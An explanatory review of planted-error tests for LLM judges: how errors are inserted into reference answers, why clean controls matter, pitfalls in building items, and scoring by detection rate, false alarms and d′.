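# Planted-Error Tests of LLM Judges: Whether Judges Notice Errors Inserted into Reference Answers, and Whether Noticing Shows Comprehension

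## What a planted-error test is

A planted-error test checks whether an automatic grader notices a mistake deliberately inserted into an answer. The grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind today's chatbots. The tester takes a correct answer to a question, makes one statement in it false, and gives the altered answer to the grader, which reports whether the answer is right, as it does in ordinary use. Because the tester knows where the mistake is, there is no dispute about whether one exists. Psychologists have long tested human readers this way, and software engineers plant bugs in programs to see how many their tests catch.

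### Why models grade answers, and why the graders need testing

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or checks text, usually an answer to a question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and describes three forms of it. The judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or score an answer with a reference solution provided.

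LLM judges are needed to grade answers to open-ended questions. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but a question such as "why did the council close the bridge?" has too many acceptable answers for any list of rules to cover. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference. They penalise correct answers that use different words, and their scores barely change when one digit in a long answer is wrong. People can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive, and the answers are getting longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on research reports, surveys and other texts that average more than 9,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text.

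LLMs now do much of the grading. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found the same trend in papers on long answers, which by their count made up about half of the papers at the main language-technology conferences in 2025. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, describes automatic grading, "often by an LLM", as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare models.

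Only 16% of the 2025 papers that Yang and colleagues counted compared their LLM judge with human graders. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, agreed with people more than 80% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better. People agreed with one another about as often. But a preference between two answers can rest on tone or thoroughness, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge would catch a false statement. The same model judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it was also given a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20.

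*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five judge models on 22 kinds of planted errors, from misspellings to wrong formulas. On average, the models missed more than half of the errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them.

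### The parts of the test

Each item starts with a question and, in many tests, a *source*, which is the passage or document that the answer must agree with. For a summary, the source is the article, and for a clinical note, it is the transcript of the consultation. Some arithmetic and general-knowledge questions have no source, so the judge must rely on its training and reasoning.

The testers start with a *reference answer*, which they hold to be correct, and make copies of it. They insert a *planted error*, a wrong statement at a known place, into one copy. (A natural error is one that a model or a person made without being asked to.) They give the judge another copy unaltered, as a *clean control*, to see whether the judge raises a false alarm. Sometimes they also show the judge a reference answer as the standard to grade against, called an *answer key*. The same text can be both the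 answer they copy and the answer key, which is one reason descriptions of these experiments are easy to misread.

A planted-error test needs a clean control, a set of answers with no inserted errors, to show how often the judge rejects answers anyway. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) reports an experiment with 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and four corrupted copies of each. In one copy, a program replaced a single number in the middle of the working with a close but incorrect one and left the final answer unchanged. The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the copies with the altered number. Without the control, a reader could have mistaken the first judge's 7% rejection rate on the altered copies for errors caught. But that judge also rejected 7% of the originals, so the altered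 number made no measurable difference to its rejection rate.

A judge might also react to any edit, whether or not it introduces an error. To rule this out, some tests include *meaning-preserving edits*, which change the wording or layout but leave the answer correct, so the grade should stay the same. Doddapaneni and colleagues collected 516 of these, and Dev and colleagues pair rewrites that should reverse the verdict with paraphrases and spacing changes that should not.

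The last part of the test is the *verdict*, which may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a choice between two answers, with or without an explanation. Testers have to decide in advance whether noticing means a lower score, a rejection, or a report that points to the false statement. These criteria can give quite different detection rates for the same judge.

### One item from start to finish

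Here is an invented source.

> The Harrow Lane footbridge opened in 1962. The council closed it in March 2019, after an inspector found rust in two of its six cables. Crews replaced the rusted cables, and the bridge reopened fourteen months after it had closed. The work cost £310,000.

The question is why the council closed the bridge and when it reopened. The reference answer reads: "The council closed it because two of its cables had rusted. It reopened in May 2020." To make the corrupted copy, the tester changes only the year, from 2020 to 2021.

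The date May 2020 does not appear in the source. A reader has to work it out by adding the fourteen months in the third sentence to March 2019 in the second. If the tester had instead changed "two of its cables" to "four of its cables", a judge could have found the error by comparing the answer with the second sentence word for word. The tester's choice of number therefore determines how much reading a judge must do to find the error.

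Suppose that the judge sees the source and the question but no answer key, and grades the clean control and the corrupted copy separately.

| Clean control | Corrupted copy | What the pair of verdicts suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect: the bridge reopened in May 2020 | The judge noticed the error and probably worked out the date from the source. |
| Correct | Incorrect: the answer leaves out the cost | The verdict is right for a bad reason. The clean control leaves out the cost too, and the judge has not mentioned the date. |
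| Correct | Correct | A miss. The judge may not have checked the date, may have miscounted the months, or may have seen the error and thought it too small to matter. |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | The judge may reject nearly everything, or hold answers to a stricter standard than the tester's. The second rejection is weak evidence of detection. |
| Incorrect | Correct | The judge has misread something, or is close to guessing. |

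A single item provides very little evidence, because the same judge may give a different verdict on a second run. Testers therefore use hundreds of items and compare rates.

What a rejection means also depends on what the judge sees. A judge with an answer key that says "May 2020" can ignore the source and simply notice that 2021 is a different number. Without the key or the source, the judge has no way to know the date, since the bridge does not exist and training cannot have taught it the answer. If it still rejected corrupted copies more often than clean ones over many such items, the most likely explanation would be that the tester's edits had left some trace in the wording.

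### Corrupting the answer or corrupting the key

In the footbridge item, the tester corrupted the answer that the judge had to grade. In another kind of experiment, the tester corrupts the answer key instead. Both involve a judge, a reference answer and a planted error, but the same verdict means opposite things in the two experiments.

Suppose the key now says that the bridge reopened in May 2021, and a student gives the true date, May 2020. If the judge marks the student wrong, it has followed the key and given no sign of noticing the error. If it marks the student right, it may have checked the source, or it may have overlooked the difference between the two dates. The right response depends on the instructions. A judge told to apply the key as it stands should mark the student wrong, while one whose task includes checking the key should report the error.

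Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, used the stricter instruction and no source. For each question they prepared two keys, the original and one naming a different person or thing, and two candidate answers, one matching each key, which gave four pairings. The judge was supposed to answer "correct" whenever the candidate matched the key, even if both were false, and "incorrect" otherwise. Judges often broke this rule, mainly by rejecting a false answer that matched a false key. Lee and colleagues attribute this to judges relying on stored knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training, over the key. A judge can therefore lose marks for correctly recognizing that an answer is false, so its score is not a rate of errors detected.

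Reference answers can contain errors that no experimenter planted. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 material discrepancies per note. Removing the reference doesn't solve the problem. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to credit too many wrong answers, while judges with references alone inherit any gaps in them. Faulty references also affect the first kind of experiment, because a supposedly clean control copied from one contains its errors.

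### Noticing and understanding

The two main questions about planted-error tests are whether the judge notices the planted error and, if it does, whether that shows it understood the source.

Finding out whether a judge notices planted errors is largely a matter of counting. The further question is whether noticing them shows *context comprehension*, which here means understanding what a text says and implies well enough to judge claims about it from that text. A judge that comprehends the footbridge passage can tell that May 2021 is wrong. It should be equally able to judge a claim that four of the cables were free of rust when the inspector visited, or that the bridge was more than fifty years old when it closed. A detection rate is evidence of this ability only under further assumptions. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) takes from measurement theory the principle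 that a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the concept they stand for. An exact count of the errors caught may therefore still be a poor measure of comprehension.

A judge that relies on memory can catch some planted errors without reading the source text, such as a wrong date for the first Moon landing. But it will also accept a true claim that the source does not support. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes faithfulness to a supplied context from correctness about the world. The judge's instructions in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) call for rejecting a claim that the context does not support "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world".

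*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) examines how much the source contributes by comparing a *blind judge*, which does not see the source, with an *informed judge*, the same model with the source in view. One case involves a natural error. A user asked what adding a second floor to a house costs on average, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an answer. The blind judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs, and the reply does read as sensible caution. The informed judge flagged it because one of the passages gave a range of prices per square foot.

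Across a larger set of claims, three judges who could not see the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. With the source, the same judges reached 0.775 to 0.795. They clearly used the source, but even without it they detected faults slightly better than chance. Not all of the improvement shows comprehension, because matching "four cables" against "two cables" requires the source but very little understanding of it.

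A wrong verdict also doesn't show that the judge is unable to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 solved when they asked it directly. When GPT-4 judged wrong answers to the same problem, it followed them and graded incorrectly.

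## How errors are planted and checked

A tester can plant an error either by having a program apply a fixed rule, such as adding one to any year, or by asking a language model for a plausible error. In the footbridge item, the rule turns "May 2020" into "May 2021", while a model might write that the council closed the bridge because of flood damage. Rule-made errors are easy to verify but often crude. Model-written errors read more naturally, but mistakes in producing them are harder to notice.

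### Planting errors by rule

The program searches the reference answer for something it can change, such as a number, a name or a verb it can negate. It makes the change and saves both versions, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, planted errors using only rules, so that the same program would work in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The five rules shift numbers by a random amount, cut off the end of the answer, shuffle its sentences, delete its names, or pad it with repeated sentences. KC applied each rule at two strengths, 0.3 and 0.6, to ten answers per language. At 0.3, the cutting rule drops the last 30% of the sentences. The judge compared each original with its damaged copy, once in each order, and chose which was better.

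Of these five rules, only the number rule is designed to plant a false statement. Removing an answer's last sentences makes it worse, but what remains may all be true, so accuracy across all five rules doesn't measure how often judges detect planted errors. KC argues that the original must be the better answer because each rule can only do damage, but this holds only if the rule changes the answer. The number rule leaves an answer with no digits unchanged. The name rule relies partly on capitalised words, so it may miss names in Hindi and Arabic, which have no capital letters.

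Rules can produce realistic errors when the material is regular enough. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests judges on step-by-step records of AI agents working with patient data. One rule multiplies or divides a dose of potassium or magnesium by ten, and another swaps in a different real patient's record number. The 60 control records contain only harmless edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal.

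When an error planted in ordinary prose makes a poor test, the reason is usually that the error is absurd. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with altered answer keys, one question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and a random swap replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor. A judge needs to know very little about the story to reject that answer, so Lee and colleagues also ran a version with plausible swaps.

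### Asking a model for the error

To get a more believable error, the tester gives a model the correct answer, describes the kind of error wanted, and tells it to change nothing else. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. The full prompt appears in the 2025 workshop version, *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. It puts square brackets around the terms to change and double braces around the terms to keep. Each replacement must be of the same kind as the original, a gas for a gas or a country for a country, and must seem credible to a non-expert. The model lists two or three candidates for each term before choosing. In the prompt's worked example, about the ozone layer, "the stratosphere" becomes "the troposphere" and "the 1980s" becomes "the late 1990s".

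People can write such errors too. Gharsallah and colleagues cite BUMP, a 2023 collection of 889 summaries, each containing one error that a person inserted. But writing errors by hand is slow and has to be repeated for every new set of questions.

A model may also fail to make the change. In *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of how judges process summaries, GPT-4o sometimes returned a short summary unaltered because it contained nothing suitable to change, such as a preposition to swap. The researchers inspected 20 pairs by hand in every run and typically found 19 or 20 sound. A filter removed the unaltered summaries. Other failures are harder to filter, because the model changes the text but leaves the statement true, or makes a different error from the one the tester asked for.

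### The FBI benchmark

Model-written errors can require a lot of human work, as they did in the FBI benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues. The team first had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts. Graduate students who knew the common failings of language models drew up 22 categories of flaw, divided into four groups.

| Group | Altered answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | "Toxicity" becomes "Tocixity"; events appear out of order |
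| Facts | 483 | 1987 becomes 1887; "electricity" becomes "magnetism" |
| Following instructions | 379 | The answer does less than the question asks |
| Reasoning | 494 | 2 + 3 = 6; the formula πr² becomes 2πr |
| Meaning-preserving edits | 516 | A paraphrase that keeps every fact |

GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the altered answers and explained each change. The team reviewed a quarter of the output in every category and revised the instructions until the results looked right. Even then, the model sometimes strayed from the requested error, produced the wrong style of error, or described the right error in its explanation but left it out of the answer. Someone reading only the explanations would miss that last problem.

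Seventeen graduate students therefore compared the altered answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They accepted an alteration only if it deserved a lower score, and were told to repair by hand any that were wrong or missing. Alterations they judged harmless were added to the meaning-preserving edits, which totaled 516. The rest of these edits were paraphrases by another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked a sample of them.

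Of the benchmark's 2,400 altered answers, 516 have harmless changes and 1,884 have a flaw. Many of these flaws are not false statements. The factual and reasoning groups contain 908 flawed answers, excluding 69 that only lack a fact. The average miss rate that Doddapaneni and colleagues report therefore covers spelling and formatting errors as well as factual and reasoning errors.

The researchers checked only a quarter of the original answers. They argue that the quality of the originals is not critical because they look at whether the altered answer scores lower than the original. That argument works only when a judge scores both versions.

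### Corruption by degrees

Most FBI items either contain a flaw or do not, but Gharsallah and colleagues vary the amount of error. They make five answers to each question, from A0, a faithful paraphrase of the reference answer, to A4, which is mostly wrong, to test whether a judge's scores fall as the errors accumulate.

A parser first marks the phrases in A0 that state facts. It skips grammatical subjects because changing one tends to ruin the whole answer. The program then drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question, and a model ranks the rest by importance. The top 80% or so go into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts. A model falsifies one group to make A1, then also falsifies a second group to make A2, and so on.

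In one of their examples, the question is whom the United States won its independence from. A1 moves the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, A2 changes the year to 1781, and A3 calls the federal holiday "an unofficial event". Only A4 changes British rule to Spanish rule. The first three still answer the question correctly, so a judge that gave them high marks might be grading only the part that answers the question.

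Gharsallah and colleagues point out the same weakness in another item, on who breaks a tie in the US Senate. The early versions change the number of a constitutional article and the count of past votes, but still give the vice president as the answer. A third item, on who wrote "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", has a different weakness. The edit replaces Stephen Foster with Henry Bishop in the first sentence, but the second still begins "Foster composed the song", probably because the parser protects grammatical subjects. A judge could find that contradiction without knowing anything about the song.

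Two evaluators compared the method's answers with an expert's on 20 questions covering all five levels, without knowing which was which. 85% of the pairs came out as ties. But the evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.113, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the ties are fairly weak evidence that the method matches an expert.

"Severity" means different things in different designs. KC uses it for the extent of the damage to the text, and Gharsallah and colleagues use it for the number of falsified facts. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* ranks errors by the harm they could do to a patient. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, sort errors by how far they are from the truth. An "obvious" error changes an Israeli music duo to a Norwegian one, and a "subtle" error changes a song's 29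 weeks in the charts to 28. A tenfold overdose is both a large numerical change and a dangerous one, but a small change to a dose can be dangerous too. Results by severity are comparable between two tests only if both define severity the same way.

### A language gap that did not exist

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which a mistake in planting the errors produced a convincing false result. The experiment compared judges in Turkish and English. For Turkish, a model read the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote two answers, one faithful to the text and one contradicting it. The English pairs came from HaluEval, a public benchmark. Three judges, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, had to pick the faithful answer from each pair.

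On pairs that DeepSeek wrote, GLM scored about 96% in English but 64% in Turkish. The gap first appeared with 50 Turkish items and persisted with 500, where the 95% confidence interval for the Turkish score was 60% to 68%. On the same items, Gemini scored 99% and DeepSeek 85%, so the three models ranked in the same order as they do in general Turkish competence.

Ballı then looked for a cause. Technical reports on the GLM models described training text that was mostly Chinese and English, which suggested that they had seen too little Turkish. Next, Ballı had Gemini write the Turkish pairs. GLM scored 100% on those, compared with 61% on a set of 200 written by DeepSeek. Ballı took this for an interaction between one judge and one writer, and made it the main finding. One clue was that DeepSeek's wrong answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. But Ballı explained this too, reasoning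 that very short answers give a judge little to go on, so the weakest judge would be affected most.

The explanation failed when Ballı read the items and found that none of the supposed wrong answers was usable. Of these answers, 81.0% were polite openings that broke off, such as "Tabii ki, iş..." ("Of course, ..."). Another 12.2% were word-for-word copies of the correct answer, so no judge could have told the two apart. The remaining 6.8% were other fragments.

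The cause was a five-token output limit in the function that handled both judging and writing. Five tokens are enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but they cut a written answer off after a few words. Gemini's answers came through separate code without this limit, which is why changing the writer seemed to fix the problem. When Ballı raised the limit for writing to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out introductory phrases, 98.8% of DeepSeek's wrong answers were usable. GLM then scored 100% on a set of 80 pairs, eliminating the gap.

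The larger sample, the replication and the change of writer had all made the false result look stronger. GLM did score lower on the broken items, but these checks measured only how the judges behaved, so they could not show that the items were broken.

The same fault distorted a real effect that Ballı measured, judges' preference for an answer with a bullet point in front of it. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, and 81% of the time when they were 16 words or more. The truncated data alone would have suggested a slight preference for plain text. Ballı acknowledges not having read the English pairs from HaluEval either.

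### The test-oracle argument

Software engineers use the term *test oracle* for a mechanical way to decide whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle, so someone has to redo the work to check the output. Ballı argues that planting errors by rule provides an oracle, but having a model write them does not. With a rule, a program can reapply the rule to the original and compare the result with the stored copy, character by character. A wrong answer that a model wrote from scratch has no such fixed relation to the original. A program cannot reliably tell whether such an answer was cut off or is just short, so a person has to read it.

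Ballı tested the first half of the argument on 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers. A program changed the first number in 30 of them and skipped the other 20 at random to imitate a silent fault. Comparing each copy with its original flagged all 20 skipped sentences and passed the 30 changed ones, with no human reading and no calls to a model.

This result was nearly certain in advance, since a string comparison always detects identical strings. The planted fault was also easier to detect than the original one. In Ballı's Turkish data, the same comparison would have flagged only the 12.2% of wrong answers that copied the correct ones and would have missed the truncated openings. The stronger part of the argument is that a tester who knows the rule can work out exactly what the altered text should be.

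A tester can get part of this benefit with model-written errors by making the model list its edits. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model insert one error into a medical answer and list what it changed. A program then tries to rebuild the altered answer from the original and the list. If the rebuild fails, the model gets one more attempt, and they discard the item if that fails too. This check catches truncated text and undeclared changes, but it cannot show that the new statement is false. They use a second model to check that, and clinicians also check a sample.

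Where no mechanical check is available, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every combination of writer, language and prompt before computing any statistics. The number comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see at least one faulty item with probability *C*, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

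To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reader must check 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. Reading 15 or 20 will expose a broken pipeline, but it can easily miss an occasional bad item.

### What each item must pass

A detection rate doesn't mean much unless the individual items are also sound. Each item needs five checks, and the footbridge answer can fail any of them.

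| Check | A corrupted copy that fails |
|---|---|
| The edit happened | The copy still says May 2020. |
| The statement is now false | The copy says "spring 2020", which is also true. |
| Nothing else changed | The copy has the wrong year and has also lost the reason for the closure. |
| Only one error is present | The copy says May 2021 and "four of its cables". |
| The original was correct | The reference answer already had the wrong month, so the clean control is wrong too. |

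A string comparison can confirm that an edit was made, but deciding whether the new statement is false usually takes judgement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asks annotators whether the altered response would misinform a user who had not seen the original, or lead them to a wrong outcome, with yes, no and borderline as the possible answers. Farrow and colleagues used a stricter test, asking 12 clinical reviewers whether an error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They said yes in 80% of the reviews, but the two reviewers of a pair agreed only 69% of the time. If an LLM judge passes one of the disputed items, it is hard to say that it missed an error.

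Some designs change the source instead of the answer, so that a correct answer becomes wrong. The check that the answer is now wrong must then cover the whole source, because another passage may still state the original fact. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) includes a check for such passages among its five requirements, and 275 of its 300 selected records met all five.

Annotators in *Time to REFLECT* (2026) compare the original and altered text side by side, with the differences marked, to confirm that nothing else changed. But changing only the target can create a contradiction, as in the song that Bishop wrote and Foster composed. The clinical study avoids this by also updating the final answer when that answer mentions the altered value. The requirement that nothing else change should therefore allow any further edits needed to make the rest of the answer consistent with the planted error.

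When a copy contains several errors, a rejection is hard to interpret, because the judge may have noticed only the easiest one. The "subtle" song item of Qiu and colleagues contains five altered details and an invented magazine citation, so they asked the judge to point to each false passage and correct it. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also puts several errors into each solution, but this matters less there because the solutions were made to train judges. Taşaltı and colleagues used only solutions that could take all four of their error types and gave each copy one type, so differences between the solutions cannot explain a difference in detection between types.

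Testers sometimes assume that the original is correct. The clinical study starts from agent records that have passed verification. Farrow and colleagues start from answers by OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 0.61 out of 1 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, so some of their originals probably already had faults. They compare each altered answer with its own original, so a fault in both versions cannot by itself explain a difference between their scores.

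## How detection is scored

Testers usually measure whether a judge noticed the error in one of four ways. They check whether the judge scores the corrupted copy lower than the clean one, prefers the clean copy when shown both, marks the corrupted copy "incorrect", or identifies the false statement and gives the right reason.

### Four measures on one item

Suppose that a judge grades the footbridge answer with the wrong year. The four measures can disagree about whether it noticed.

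| Measure | What the judge does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in score | Gives both copies 8 out of 10 | Miss |
| Preference | Picks the clean copy when it sees the two together | Catch |
| Yes-or-no report | Calls the corrupted copy correct, since it gives the right cause | Miss |
| Place and reason | Writes that the bridge reopened in May 2020, not May 2021 | Catch |

This behaviour is consistent, since the judge found the wrong year but treated it as minor. Conversely, a judge that rejects the copy only because it omits the cost passes the yes-or-no measure but fails on place and reason.

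Detection also depends on the scoring scale. A judge using a three-point scale cannot take off half a mark for a wrong year. When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened their scale from three points to five, detection improved slightly.

A preference is easier to get right, because two nearly identical texts side by side show the judge where to look. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by generating the two texts separately. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a flaw in a single turn. They also had judges score each conversation alone, from 1 to 10. The two methods ranked the judges similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.809, where 1 would mean the same order.

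### Counting false alarms as well as catches

Every measure yields two rates, a detection rate *H* from the corrupted answers and a false-alarm rate *F* from the clean controls.

*H* = corrupted answers flagged / all corrupted answers

*F* = clean controls flagged / all clean controls

balanced accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*) / 2

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The last quantity, pronounced "d-prime", comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. The theory assumes that each answer produces some level of suspicion in the judge. The levels for corrupted and uncorrupted answers form two overlapping bell curves, with corrupted answers higher on average. The judge flags every answer above a threshold. The function *z* converts a share into a distance along a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. *d*′ is the distance between the centres of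 the two curves in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold makes the judge catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but doesn't change *d*′. The criterion, *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2, locates the threshold, and a negative value means that the judge flags readily.

Suppose two judges each grade 100 corrupted and 100 clean answers. Judge A flags 90 of the corrupted answers and 60 of the clean ones, while Judge B flags 70 corrupted answers and 5 clean ones.

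| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| *d*′ | 1.03 | 2.17 |
| Criterion *c* | −0.77 | 0.56 |

Judge A looks better on detection rate alone. Judge B is much better at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* uses the difference *H* − *F*, which is 0.30 for A and 0.65 for B. This difference always equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. When the paper's judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty records in which the fault had left the final answer unchanged. The difference was −0.01, although the detection rate alone, at more than one half, would have looked like partial success.

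Ordinary accuracy can mislead too, because it doesn't show which kind of mistake has increased. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, and varied how much checking the recommending assistant claimed to have done. As these claims grew more detailed, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Judges still caught at least 99% of the errors, and *d*′ rose slightly overall, but the false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. The judges had become more inclined to reject recommendations, so a more capable model would not have been the obvious remedy.

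With detection rates that high, *d*′ needs careful interpretation because it can depend on the number of errors tested. A rate of exactly 1 makes *z* infinite, so researchers adjust the counts first. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), a study of models that look for defects in documents, describes the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count. A judge that catches 100 errors out of 100 then gets a *z* of about 2.58, while one that catches 20 out of 20 gets 1.98. The difference comes entirely from the number of items.

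### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Tests often contain about as many corrupted answers as clean ones, but wrong answers may be much rarer in real use. Suppose 5% of 2,000 real answers are wrong, and judges A and B do as well on natural errors as on planted ones. A flags 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 1,140 of the 1,900 right ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. B flags 70 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about 42% of its flags are correct.

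A catches 20 errors that B misses, but it raises 1,045 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed error does more than about 52 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true of errors in drug doses, but it is hard to imagine for most uses.

The same arithmetic applies to the clinical study's strongest judge, which had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If 5% of records contained a fault, 63% of its warnings would be right. If only 1% of records did, 25% of its warnings would be right.

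False alarms also distort estimates of how often a model is wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on statistical testing with imperfect judges, uses this relation:

share flagged = *F* + (*H* − *F*) × true error rate

With a true error rate of 5%, judge A would flag 61.5% of answers and judge B 8.25%. A tester who knows *H* and *F* can solve the equation for the true rate, but with a judge like A, a small mistake in *F* changes the estimate a lot. If the tester believed that A's false-alarm rate was 57% instead of 60%, the estimate would be about 14% instead of 5%.

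### What the FBI benchmark measured

In the 2024 FBI benchmark, judges missed more than half of the planted flaws on average, but that average combines three definitions of a miss. When a judge scored one answer at a time, Doddapaneni and colleagues counted a miss if the altered answer got the same score as the original. Read literally, this rule counts a higher score as a detection. When a judge compared the two answers, they counted a miss if it did not choose the original as better. When a judge had the original as an answer key, they counted a miss if it gave the altered answer a perfect score.

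GPT-4-Turbo was the best judge tested without a key. The table shows its results on factual errors and how often it correctly left harmless edits alone. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate because the harmless edits were not limited to factual questions.

| How GPT-4-Turbo graded | Factual flaws missed | Harmless edits left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
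| One answer, with an explanation | 54% | 71% | 0.585 |
| One answer, with a list of grading criteria | 73% | 96% | 0.615 |
| Two answers, with criteria and rules | 42% | 72% | 0.65 |
| One answer, with an answer key | 11% | 63% | 0.76 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded from the errors judges missed that simple prompts worked better than detailed ones for scoring single answers. That advantage disappears when the scoring also counts harmless edits, because the detailed prompt mostly made the judge less likely to deduct marks.

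Giving judges the answer key improved detection under both scoring rules, but the looser rule exaggerates the gain because it counts a deduction for any reason as a catch. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a key missed only 1% of factual flaws, fewer than any other judge. But it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.56, close to guessing.

Some judges mentioned a flaw when explaining their verdict but left the score unchanged. To see how often this happened, Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to search the explanations for reported mistakes in cases where both answers had received the same score. Counting these mentions as catches improved the results only slightly. The clinical study reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found the same behaviour in nine, where the judge's explanation acknowledged that a reported value contradicted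 the patient's record.

### When the marking scheme has no place for the error

A score can also stay the same because the marking scheme never asks about the false statement. Medical benchmarks often grade with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, and a model decides whether the answer meets each one. Farrow and colleagues tested three such benchmarks by grading their medical answers with and without the inserted error. They summarised each set of *N* pairs with a paired AUROC:

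AUROC = (original scored higher + ½ × ties) / *N*

A value of 1 means the original always scored higher, and 0.5 means the scores did not separate the two versions. The best result was 0.599, on HealthBench, and HealthBench Professional was near chance. Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks.

AUROC should be reported with the tie rate, because very different graders can get the same score. An AUROC of 0.60 could come from a grader that ties on 80% of pairs and prefers the original on the rest, or from one that never ties and prefers the altered answer on 40% of pairs. The first grader misses most of the inserted errors, while the second is unreliable. Farrow and colleagues therefore also report wins, ties and losses. Their graders fell between these extremes, since the altered answer sometimes scored higher.

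The rubrics probably account for much of the failure. HealthBench averages 11.45 criteria per question and HealthBench Professional 2.16, so a Professional rubric is less likely to mention the altered fact. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Rubrics did better on errors their writers could foresee, such as telling a seriously ill patient to wait, and badly on wrong doses and thresholds, which are hard to list in advance. Two other grader models also produced mostly ties on HealthBench. Some of these graders might have noticed a wrong dose if asked about it, but they could not record it under a criterion such as "advises the patient to see a doctor".

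For a separate set of medical questions with known correct answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest errors, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, and AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662.

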